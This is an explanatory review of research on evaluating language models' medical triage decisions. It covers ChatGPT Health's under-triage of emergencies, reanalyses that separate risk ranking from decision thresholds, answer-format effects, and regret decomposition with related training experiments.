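OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes based on 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only the patient's symptoms and history and another with measurements such as blood tests and vital signs.

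They then ran every vignette under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions covered every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. They asked the service for a short explanation, one of four letters, and a confidence figure. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The service had to pick a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

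Three physicians independently used published guidelines to choose the correct letter for each vignette, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted only one letter for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half, which were edge cases.

Among the clear cases, ChatGPT Health chose the right letter for 93% of the B cases and 77% of the C cases, but for only 35% of the A cases and 48% of the D cases. On A cases it erred on the side of caution, usually by advising the patient to book an appointment, and it sent none of these patients to the emergency department. On D cases it erred by under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. In 33 of the 64 responses to these cases, it told a patient with an emergency to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

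Those 64 responses came from four vignettes covering two illnesses. One patient was having an asthma attack that his inhaler had not stopped. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones. Their supplement gives the results by scenario:

| Emergency | Version | Responses below D |
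|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | Both | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The service's explanations often mentioned a warning sign and then discounted it. For example, one described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. This reasoning could come from a system that underestimates the danger or from one that recognizes it but requires more certainty before acting.

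In the edge cases, 13% of responses departed from the usual letter when a friend or relative offered reassurance, compared with 3% without it. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

### Replies to the study

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson also told Gizmodo that ChatGPT was a work in progress and that the study scored immediate triage decisions. Referees had raised related doubts before publication. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one recommended letting the service answer freely, and later pointed out that if the 16 conditions barely changed the answers, the service had not really faced 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that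 requiring a letter as the answer made the results reproducible. They conceded that they had tried only one prompt template, and argued that real users would probably get worse advice because they leave things out.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers performance in real triage the decisive test for these systems, and thinks human clinicians still do better there.

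The most detailed reply came from a group in Australia. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes through six leading models, without the variations in race, reassurance and so on. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. On the four emergency vignettes, the rate of under-triage was:

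| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored all the free-text answers by converting them into letters. Every free-text answer they scored as a miss got a C, and most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if some condition held, such as a high glucose reading. The four-letter scale has no letter for that advice. In 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

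In an earlier version of this paper, the group argued that natural conversation rescues triage performance, but they withdrew the claim because the new results did not support it in general. They also accept that their design cannot fully separate changes in a model's recommendations from changes in how the scorers classify them. The physician who audited a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once, as the benchmark specified.

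These results show that the 52% figure doesn't describe leading models in general. They don't explain why ChatGPT Health answered as it did, because the group could not test the service.

### Reading choices against an ROC curve

To separate the two faults, an evaluator needs the system's estimate of the probability that each patient has an emergency. The study's confidence figures can't replace that estimate, because they express how sure the service is of its letter. They also differed little between correct and wrong letters, with means of 79% and 76%, and the difference was no longer significant once Ramaswamy and colleagues compared responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same problem. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 96% were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that a chatbot under-triaged.

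If the model states a probability of emergency for each patient, the evaluator can draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 callers, of whom 100 have an emergency, and gives each caller one of five probabilities. The last two columns show the results if it referred everyone at or above each probability.

| Stated probability | Emergencies | Other callers | Emergencies caught | False-alarm rate |
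|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 70% | 4% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 90% | 13% |
| 5% | 9 | 171 | 99% | 32% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 609 | 100% | 100% |

Each row gives one point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity, the share of emergencies caught, on the vertical. Joining the points gives the curve, which shows the combinations of the two rates the model could achieve with its own estimates if it applied one threshold to everyone.

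The evaluator then asks the model for its recommendations and plots their two error rates. Suppose the model catches 70% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 4%. That point lies on the curve, where a threshold of 50% would put it. For a user who considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold should be about 9%, which here means referring everyone whose estimated risk is 20% or above. Total harm would fall from 340 (30 missed emergencies × 10 + 40 needless referrals) to 220 (10 × 10 + 120). This improvement requires changing only the model's threshold, not its estimates.

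Now suppose the model catches 50% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 13%. A single threshold with that many false alarms would have caught 90%, so the point lies far below the curve and no threshold on the stated probabilities can produce it. The model may not be using its own estimates, may be choosing partly at random, or may be applying different thresholds to different callers. For example, if it used a threshold of 80% for half the callers and 5% for the other half, it would catch about 70% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 17%. A single threshold with that false-alarm rate would catch more than 90%.

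A point can also lie above the curve, which means the model's choices draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. A point on the curve does not prove that the model applies a consistent threshold, since it could reach the same two rates by referring different people. The evaluator should therefore also count how many individual decisions match the threshold rule.

### The July 2026 reanalysis

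Yamin and colleagues' triage study applied this method to the ChatGPT Health vignettes. The main analysis uses 576 of the 960 cases, with 64 emergencies and 512 others. It leaves out the 384 edge cases in which the physicians accepted either C or D. A second analysis covers 1,248 cases, including the textbook emergencies and further scenarios about suicidal thoughts. It counts a case as an emergency whenever the physicians accepted D, which raises the number of emergencies to 640.

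The researchers could not rerun the product because the January version is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its safeguards or its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). They used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in, because the service reportedly ran on it, and compared it with GPT-5.4, two Claude models and two DeepSeek models. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, which gave 18 configurations. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.

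The models ranked patients very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in the main analysis and 0.88 to 0.94 at high reasoning on the wider set. Their choices differed much more. ChatGPT Health's published answers caught 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, while the other model families in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Because of this contrast, Yamin and colleagues blame how the models weigh errors more than their diagnostic ability.

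Which pattern is better depends on how bad the user considers a missed emergency compared with a needless trip. ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64 emergencies and raised about 50 false alarms among the 512 other cases. A model that caught all 64 emergencies with a 28% false-alarm rate would have raised about 143. ChatGPT Health's record is preferable only to someone who thinks a missed emergency is less than 2.8 times as bad as a needless trip (93 fewer false alarms divided by 33 more missed emergencies). Few patients or doctors would choose a ratio that low for a collapsing airway.

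The researchers also fitted an implied cost ratio to each configuration's decisions when the prompt stated no priorities. They could use all 1,248 cases because the fit compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and needs no answer key. The default ratios ranged from moderately to strongly weighted towards safety. They varied widely between models, and even between reasoning levels of one model, so a hospital that raised the reasoning setting could unknowingly change its triage policy. The fitted rule generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions.

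### Stated ratios and thresholds from reviewed cases

Next, the researchers told the models how to weigh the errors, at ratios of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5, 10 and 100. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than the ratio required, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold directly instead of the ratio gave similar results. The researchers also told the models that they had training in decision analysis and should minimise expected cost, which is more help than an ordinary hospital instruction would give.

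With a stated ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. On the wider set, it rose by roughly 30%, and needless referrals increased slightly.

A hospital can also set the threshold outside the model. Its clinicians review a sample of local cases and state how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. A program then tries every threshold on the model's stated probabilities and keeps the one with the least total harm, weighted by that ratio. If the clinicians choose a ratio of 5 and the model's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is about 17%. If the model overstates risk, the search might return 40%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. The hospital can then apply the 40% threshold itself, or state a ratio of 1.5 in the prompt to get the decisions that a ratio of 5 should produce.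 The second option depends on the model following the instruction.

Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases matters because most of the 18 configurations gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Such a threshold compensates for a systematic error without correcting the probabilities, as long as the model still ranks patients well and the error does not drift over time. Yamin and colleagues found the best thresholds and scored them on the same vignettes, so their results show the best each model could have done and are weak evidence of how a threshold would perform on a hospital's next patients.

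The best threshold also depends on the mix of cases in the sample. The main analysis has eight other patients for every emergency, so at a cost ratio of 5, another percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if it catches at least 1.6 points more of the emergencies (8/5). In the wider set, where just over half the cases are emergencies, 0.2 points is enough. A hospital that reviewed mostly dramatic cases would therefore choose a threshold too low for its ordinary callers. Reviewers may also mark a patient as having needed emergency care because a 10% chance of disaster seemed enough to them. Their caution is then already in the label, and applying a cost ratio of 5 counts it twice.

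### How much of the failure the threshold explains

The reanalysis makes a good case that capable models can rank these patients well and still choose very differently. Its conclusion about ChatGPT Health is less well supported.

The service's point lies below GPT-5-mini's curve. At a 10% false-alarm rate, using GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the service did, so a high threshold explains only part of the gap. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the service may not have acted on one consistent set of priorities. The gap is much smaller on the wider set. Stating a ratio also brought a large gain without more false alarms. A lower threshold alone would normally have increased them, so this too suggests that the starting point was below the curve.

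All the default ratios leaned towards safety, including that of GPT-5-mini, the stand-in for ChatGPT Health, but ChatGPT Health's own record leans the other way. The service's reluctance to refer patients to the emergency department therefore probably came from something other than the underlying model's usual priorities, such as OpenAI's instructions or the form of the question. ChatGPT Health chose among four options, one of which was to see a doctor within two days, whereas GPT-5-mini chose between yes and no. Holding back is less dangerous when the alternative is an early appointment, so a higher threshold for the emergency department is then reasonable. GPT-5-mini's decisions at medium and high reasoning did match the service's published answers better than any other model's, which supports using it as the stand-in.

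The service's own letters allow a check without a stand-in. According to the supplement, it chose the emergency department in 35 of the 160 responses where the correct answer was C (22%), but in only 4 of the 32 responses about the asthma patient (12.5%). If it had ranked risk correctly and applied one threshold, it would have sent the asthma patient there at least as often as patients who could safely wait a day. The service therefore seems to have rated his risk too low, unless the physicians rated it too high.

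That second possibility has a large effect on the result. If the asthma scenario had counted as an edge case, the main analysis would have left it out, and ketoacidosis would have been the only emergency. The service sent 27 of the 32 ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department, so its sensitivity would have been 84% instead of 48%, with the same false-alarm rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the asthma label clear, since rising carbon dioxide signals that the patient's breathing may soon fail, and the guidelines they cite support them. But with that one label changed, the service would send 84% of emergencies to hospital and would no longer look like a system that puts saving resources far above safety.

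The wider set has the opposite problem. For 448 of its 640 emergencies, the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the original edge cases of this kind, ChatGPT Health chose C 73% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored that choice as correct, while Yamin and colleagues count the same answers as missed emergencies. The two scorings draw the line between urgent and emergency at different levels of risk, and neither is a factual mistake.

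The value judgement in "needs emergency care" affects the stated probabilities as well as the labels, because the researchers asked for the probability that the patient "genuinely" needed to be admitted to the emergency room now. Suppose two models both estimate a 5% chance that the asthma patient will have respiratory failure overnight. One treats a 5% risk as enough to need emergency care and answers 90%. The other applies a stricter standard and answers 20%. If both then refer him, the fit allows the first model a threshold of up to 90% but the second only one below 20%, so the second seems to give more weight to missed emergencies. Yet both made the same choice about the same risk. Asking for the probability of respiratory failure within 24 hours would avoid this problem.

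The 576 responses also come from only 36 vignettes, 4 of them emergencies, each repeated 16 times with changes in detail that mostly made no difference. An AUROC of 0.95 on this set mainly reflects how a model ranks those 4 vignettes against the other 32. It is good evidence that the models can tell these two emergencies from sore throats and moles, but it shows little about emergencies in general.

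### The answer format as a rival explanation

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) instead places the fault between the model's assessment of the patient and its answer. It examined the internal activity of three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3, on the 60 vignettes written in a patient's style. Each model answered each vignette once with a letter and once in free text.

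The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the physicians had accepted D for that patient. Its AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 on the part of the prompt containing the patient's story, whichever answer format the prompt used. At the last position before the model produced its letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, which is close to guessing. Internal features that responded to medical text were active during the story and inactive just before the letter. In both Gemma models, features tied to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the measurable direct contribution to the choice of letter.

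On this account, the model registers the urgency, but little of that information reaches the answer. Telling it how bad each kind of error is wouldn't fix this, because the problem arises when the assessment is turned into a letter. Results from the smaller Gemma model support this fairly directly. It was right in 55% of cases when it answered with a letter and 72% when it answered in free text. In 13 of the 14 cases that only free text got right, the letter was B and the free-text answer was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, accuracy with letters rose to 70%. How a model weighs missed emergencies against needless referrals shouldn't depend on the letter beside an option, so most of this model's gap between the two formats didn't come from that weighing.

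The effect was reversed in the other two models. Free text was 10 points less accurate than letters for the larger Gemma model and 7 points less accurate for Qwen, although the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. The format explanation therefore doesn't predict that letters cause under-triage in general.

The evidence from inside the models is also correlational, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. When they suppressed or boosted features associated with the format in the smaller Gemma model, no more than 2 of its 60 answers changed. The high AUROCs may also be inflated. The researchers tested the classifier on each vignette after training it on the other 59, but each scenario appears twice, with and without measurements, and both versions have the same correct answer. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on having seen the other version in training. Unlike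 these models, ChatGPT Health wrote an explanation before giving its letter, so the position just before the letter came after that explanation, not directly after the instructions.

The two accounts are compatible. In both, a model can have good information about a patient's risk and still give bad advice, and a format could cause this by shifting the threshold. To test this, an evaluator would have to vary the stated cost ratio and the answer format in one experiment, with the same models and patients. Yamin and colleagues varied the ratio but always asked for yes or no, and the Australian group varied the format but never stated a ratio. If the implied ratio stays the same in every format, the threshold is a property of the model. If it changes but the choices stay on the curve, the format moves the threshold, and a stated ratio may move it back. If the choices fall below the curve only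 when the model must pick a letter, the format is losing information about risk, and no stated ratio will recover it.

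## Splitting the loss between wrong probabilities and wrong choices

The dispute over ChatGPT Health was hard to settle partly because nobody knew the correct probability of an emergency for each patient, or how much weight the service gave to each outcome. An evaluator who builds the cases can specify both. Each case then has a best action, and the evaluator can measure how much worse the model's choice is and how much of the difference comes from a wrong probability.

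### Three actions for every case

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this by comparing three actions. The model's action is the one it chose. The implied action is the one with the lowest expected cost if the model's stated probability were correct. The optimal action has the lowest expected cost under the reference probability. The evaluator works out the expected cost of all three using the reference probability, and then subtracts:

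total regret = cost of the model's action − cost of the optimal action

belief loss = cost of the implied action − cost of the optimal action

optimization residual = cost of the model's action − cost of the implied action

When the last two lines are added, the cost of the implied action cancels, so

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

Suppose a caller has a 30% chance of an emergency, a missed event costs 8 and a false alarm costs 2. The threshold is 2/10, or 20%. Acting has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and holding has one of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so acting is optimal. Two models make different mistakes about this caller:

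| | Gives 35%, holds | Gives 15%, acts |
|---|---|---|
| Implied action | Act | Hold |
| Belief loss | 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 | 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0 |
| Optimization residual | 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0 | 1.4 − 2.4 = −1.0 |
| Total regret | 1.0 | 0 |

The model that gives 35% is slightly wrong about the risk, but its number is on the correct side of the threshold, so the whole loss comes from its choice. The model that gives 15% chooses the right action, so a test that scored only actions would give it full marks, but its wrong probability would mislead a nurse who read the number and decided for herself. Belief loss cannot be negative, because no action has a lower expected loss than the optimal one. The residual is negative whenever the model chooses a better action than its stated probability implies.

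The loss from a wrong action is the sum of the two error costs multiplied by the distance between the reference probability and the threshold, here 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. Mistakes about borderline cases therefore add little loss. As with net benefit, an error in the stated probability matters only if it crosses the threshold. An answer of 95% would add no loss here. If the error costs were 5 and 5, however, the threshold would be 50%, and the same answer would imply a needless referral, with a belief loss of 2.0. An evaluator who wants to detect bad probabilities has to try several thresholds.

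Averages can mislead because positive and negative residuals cancel. If one model made both of the mistakes in the table, on two different callers, its average belief loss would be 0.5 and its average residual would be 0. These averages would suggest that the model's only problem is estimating risk, even though its only harmful action was on the caller whose risk it had judged well enough. Reporting how often the model's action matches the implied one, as Sun and colleagues do in some of their comparisons, guards against this.

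They also normalize the results before averaging across cost tables, because costs of 80 and 20 describe the same priorities as 8 and 2 but produce regrets ten times as large. They divide each regret by the largest one possible under its table. With costs of 8 and 2, the largest possible regret is 8, the cost of holding when the event is certain, so a regret of 1.0 becomes 12.5%. Normalized figures still depend on which probabilities and costs the test contains, and Sun and colleagues advise against comparing them between tasks.

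### Experiments on people

The idea comes from research on how people read charts. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of people who look at a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a parking lot. Leaving it unsalted on a freezing night loses 100 points, and salting it needlessly loses 10. People don't have to state a probability. Instead, the method calculates the score a perfectly rational agent could get if its only evidence were the person's choices. The gap between that score and the best possible score is belief loss, and the rest of the person's loss is optimization loss. Someone who salts only when the chart shows a low risk of frost has evidently read the chart, because reversing every choice would give the best possible score. All of that person's loss is therefore optimization loss. But a yes-or-no choice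 reveals little about what the person believed, so Wu and colleagues suggest asking for beliefs directly to get a more precise split.

The split is meaningful only if the participant could have worked out the best action. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. In 39, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to identify the right decision. In the other 29, participants had to guess what they were supposed to achieve, and a guess that differed from the researchers' goal could look like a bias. The same objection applies when a language model has to recommend an action without knowing how harmful each error would be.

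### Results on current models

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark meant to satisfy this condition. Each case gives the model a table of past examples, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and a new example whose outcome is unknown. The chance of a yes outcome depends only on how many features are present. With five features, the table has 300 rows, 50 for each count from zero to five. If 15 of the 50 rows with three features present have a yes outcome, the correct probability for a new example with three is 30%.

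The reference probabilities ran from 2% to 98% in steps of 2 points, and the researchers presented each table in five different row orders. In one prompt, they asked for a probability and said they would score it by the quadratic rule. In separate prompts, they asked for a decision under nine pairs of costs, each adding up to 10, which put the threshold at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. They tested ten models, eight of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 18 settings in all.

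On tables with no features or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly error at any threshold. Neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. With five features every setting lost something. These are some of the normalized averages:

| Model and reasoning effort | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
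| GPT-5.5, none | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 1.6% | 2.6% | −1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 4.5% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 9.3% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. A model that chose by coin flip would have a total regret of about 22% on this test, because half its choices would be right and many of the wrong ones would be close calls. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had a total regret of 14.9% with three features, about two-thirds of the coin-flip figure.

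Less reasoning mostly harmed the choices. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave probabilities at least as good as with more reasoning, but their residuals were much larger. The prompts required a one-line answer, so a model with its reasoning switched off had to weigh the outcomes without writing anything down. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, did about as well with less reasoning as with more.

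Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning is a real example of the model that gives 15% and acts. Its choices had a lower loss than those of any other setting, but 13 of the other 17 settings had a lower belief loss. It seems to have based its choices on something better than the probabilities it reported.

### Checking the source of each loss

A positive residual can mean that the model applied the costs wrongly, or that it applied them correctly to a different probability from the one it reported. To separate these explanations for GPT-5.5, Sun and colleagues gave the model its own earlier probability without the evidence and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning, the model took the action implied by its reported probability 98.4% of the time when it answered the probability and decision questions separately, and 100% of the time when it was given the probability. Since it could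 do the calculation, its small residual probably came from using a slightly different probability when it decided.

Without reasoning, agreement was 87.0% when the questions were separate and 87.7% when the number was supplied. With the number supplied, the model only had to compare one probability with one pair of costs, yet it still got about one decision in eight wrong. This suggests that the model applies the costs incorrectly, although it may also have disregarded the number. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) had earlier used a "pure gambling" task to test reasoning about expected value separately from confidence estimation.

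The nine decisions also allow a consistency check that doesn't use the model's stated probability. As the threshold rises, a consistent model should act up to some point and hold above it. If it acts at 10%, 20% and 30% and holds at 40% and above, its choices imply a probability between 30% and 40%. If it holds at 20% and acts at 30%, no probability fits its choices. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had a single switch point in every case. Without reasoning, it had one in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. Llama 4 Scout's share of cases with a single switch point fell from 100% with no features to 56% with five, and Qwen 3.6's fell from 71% to 45%. For the better reasoning models, the switch points were close to the probabilities they reported.

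Sun and colleagues report that wrong probabilities are the main source of loss for strong models on the harder tables. A check of belief loss weakens this finding, because the prompt did not tell the models that only the number of features present matters. Ten different combinations have three of five features present, so only about five of the 50 rows with three features match the new example exactly. A model that counts exact matches might find the outcome in two of those five and answer 40%, when the reference probability is 30%.

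The researchers recalculated the results using the share among exact matches as the reference. Average regret fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five. With five features, the change removed all 2.1 points of total regret for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and 1.9 of the 2.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. Most of these models' loss on the hardest tables therefore came from assuming a different rule. Relying on five rows and ignoring the other 45 may be poor statistics, but the prompt did not contain enough information to make the reference probability the only defensible answer. The harder cases were therefore underspecified by Hullman and colleagues' standard. Tables with no features or one feature do not have this problem because the two references are the same there.

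### Training the parts separately

The same study used the split as a target for training. The method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. (Yamin and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to make choices coherent.) Starting each time from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Sun and colleagues tried four kinds of reward:

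- The probability reward was 1 minus the squared distance between the stated and the reference probability.
- The decision reward was 1 minus the normalized regret of the model's action, with no question about probability.
- The mixed training used the probability reward on half the prompts and the decision reward on the other half.
- The sequential training asked for a probability, rewarded its accuracy, then asked for a decision in the same conversation and rewarded the model for taking the action its own number implied.

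They trained a separate copy of the model for each reward on each of three tasks. The first task used the synthetic tables with five features. The weather task described seven atmospheric conditions in words and asked whether to issue a hail warning. Its reference probabilities came from HailFinder, a Bayesian network of 56 variables that experts designed for forecasting severe weather. In the clinical task, the model read notes on an artificial patient and decided whether to order further evaluation for pneumonia or a common cold. Another Bayesian network generated the patients, and an AI system wrote the notes. All three tasks used the same nine pairs of costs.

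The table shows how much each measure changed from the untrained model, in percentage points of normalized regret. Negative numbers are improvements. The first three columns of figures come from asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and the last from asking for them one after the other in the same conversation.

| Task | Reward | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret, same conversation |
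|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Probability | −3.1 | −4.5 | +1.4 | −4.6 |
| | Decision | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| | Mixed | −4.2 | −4.8 | +0.6 | −4.2 |
| | Sequential | −4.1 | −4.6 | +0.5 | −4.6 |
| Weather | Probability | −2.4 | −12.5 | +10.1 | −11.1 |
| | Decision | −18.4 | −2.0 | −16.5 | −3.2 |
| | Mixed | −15.9 | −13.6 | −2.3 | −12.3 |
| | Sequential | −0.8 | −13.6 | +12.8 | −12.2 |
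| Clinical | Probability | −2.5 | −7.9 | +5.4 | −3.7 |
| | Decision | −18.0 | −3.5 | −14.5 | −7.3 |
| | Mixed | −15.3 | −6.9 | −8.4 | −8.9 |
| | Sequential | −4.2 | −7.6 | +3.4 | −11.4 |

Better probabilities did not automatically produce better decisions. On the weather task, the probability reward cut belief loss by 12.5 points but total regret by only 2.4. The residual rose by 10.1 points because the model's stated probabilities improved while its choices hardly changed, leaving those choices further short of what the probabilities implied. The rise does not mean that the model became worse at choosing. When the model could see its stated probability while deciding, regret fell by 11.1 points, so the improved estimate was useful for decisions.

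Sequential training had the same weakness, more severely. It was among the best methods when the test matched its training format, but on the weather task its gain nearly disappeared when the test asked the two questions separately. A hospital that trained a model this way would have to make it state a probability before every recommendation.

Mixed training was the most dependable, with clear gains on all three tasks in both formats. On weather and clinical cases it did slightly worse than the decision reward when the model was asked only what to do, but it did better in the same-conversation format. It also left the model with probabilities that a person could use.

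### Whether decision training teaches a shortcut

The decision reward produced the largest improvements in the table but barely improved the stated probabilities on the weather task. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learned to go straight from the evidence and costs to an action. For instance, it might learn to issue a warning for certain descriptions of cloud and wind whenever a miss costs 7 or more, without ever working out the chance of hail. On the weather task, agreement between its actions and its stated probabilities fell by 12 points. When it had to state a probability before choosing, the improvement shrank from 18.4 points to 3.2, possibly because the inaccurate probability influenced its decision.

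Other results fit the shortcut less well. On the clinical task, the decision reward raised agreement by 18 points and cut belief loss by 3.5. The trained model also kept its advantage on a harder version of the task, where an added option to defer created two thresholds instead of one. There, the decision reward cut total regret by 12.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the probability reward. A model that had only memorized what to do under nine pairs of costs should not have been able to do this.

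Another possible explanation is that the model learned to judge risk better, but only on the kind of prompt it had trained on. The decision prompts let it reason briefly before answering, and it may have estimated the probability well there but not when asked for it directly. The weather results can't distinguish this from a shortcut, because the study measured only the final answers. Reading the model's reasoning before each decision would be a first step toward telling the two apart.

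Sun and colleagues also tested whether training on thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% carried over to the five thresholds between and outside them. It did for every method except the decision reward, which had produced no detectable gain even on the thresholds it trained on. The test therefore can't show whether a shortcut would still work if the costs changed. They ran it only on the synthetic tables. Repeating it on the weather task, where decision training worked best, would be much more informative.

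A shortcut matters to an evaluator even when the decisions are good. With the decision-trained weather model, nobody could infer a cost ratio from the stated probabilities, and a forecaster could not check a warning by asking the model how likely hail is.

Training a model on its actions does not have to break the link between its beliefs and its actions. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text to decide when they had seen enough evidence to answer. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object, and before each move it writes down which cups are still possible. The reward scored each move against the exact probabilities and did not depend on the written list, so guessing between two remaining cups was penalized even if the guess was right. When the evidence was insufficient and their own list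 still named several possibilities, the untrained models answered on 3% to 68% of turns. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%, although their lists had not become consistently more accurate.

The settings differ, but a likely reason for the contrast is that Sin and colleagues' agents wrote their belief immediately before acting and training adjusted the belief and the action together, whereas Sun and colleagues' decision reward never involved a stated probability. An evaluator who wants stated beliefs and actions to stay connected should probably keep both in the text that the training updates.

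A repeat of Sun and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results. Mixed training again reduced regret on every task in both formats. Sequential training did little for this model, with no gain on any task when the questions came separately. (The figures for the probability reward on the weather task are unreliable, because the reported change in belief loss is 46.6 points in one format and 5.3 in the other, although both formats ask the same probability question.)

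### When the probability is not the one used, or not known

The split treats the model's stated probability as the one it acts on. If a model reports 15% but acts on 30%, the evaluator records a belief loss and a negative residual that cancels it, even though the only error is in the reported probability. Sun and colleagues state that they do not assume the report is faithful. Smolin and Wilder caution that a model may not choose by first producing a probability and then applying a rule to it, even if its stated probabilities predict its choices well.

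Researchers can instead read the model's belief from its internal activity. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid to find a key and open a door. They trained classifiers to decode the model's position and other facts from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then measured how much value each move gave up compared with the best move under the decoded belief. This gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded belief became less precise.

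Decoding does not solve the problem, though, because editing the decoded activations gave the researchers only limited control over the model's moves. Information that a classifier can find may therefore not drive the choice. In three cases the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked its way, but the model then moved into the wall. The results also come from one model on one grid.

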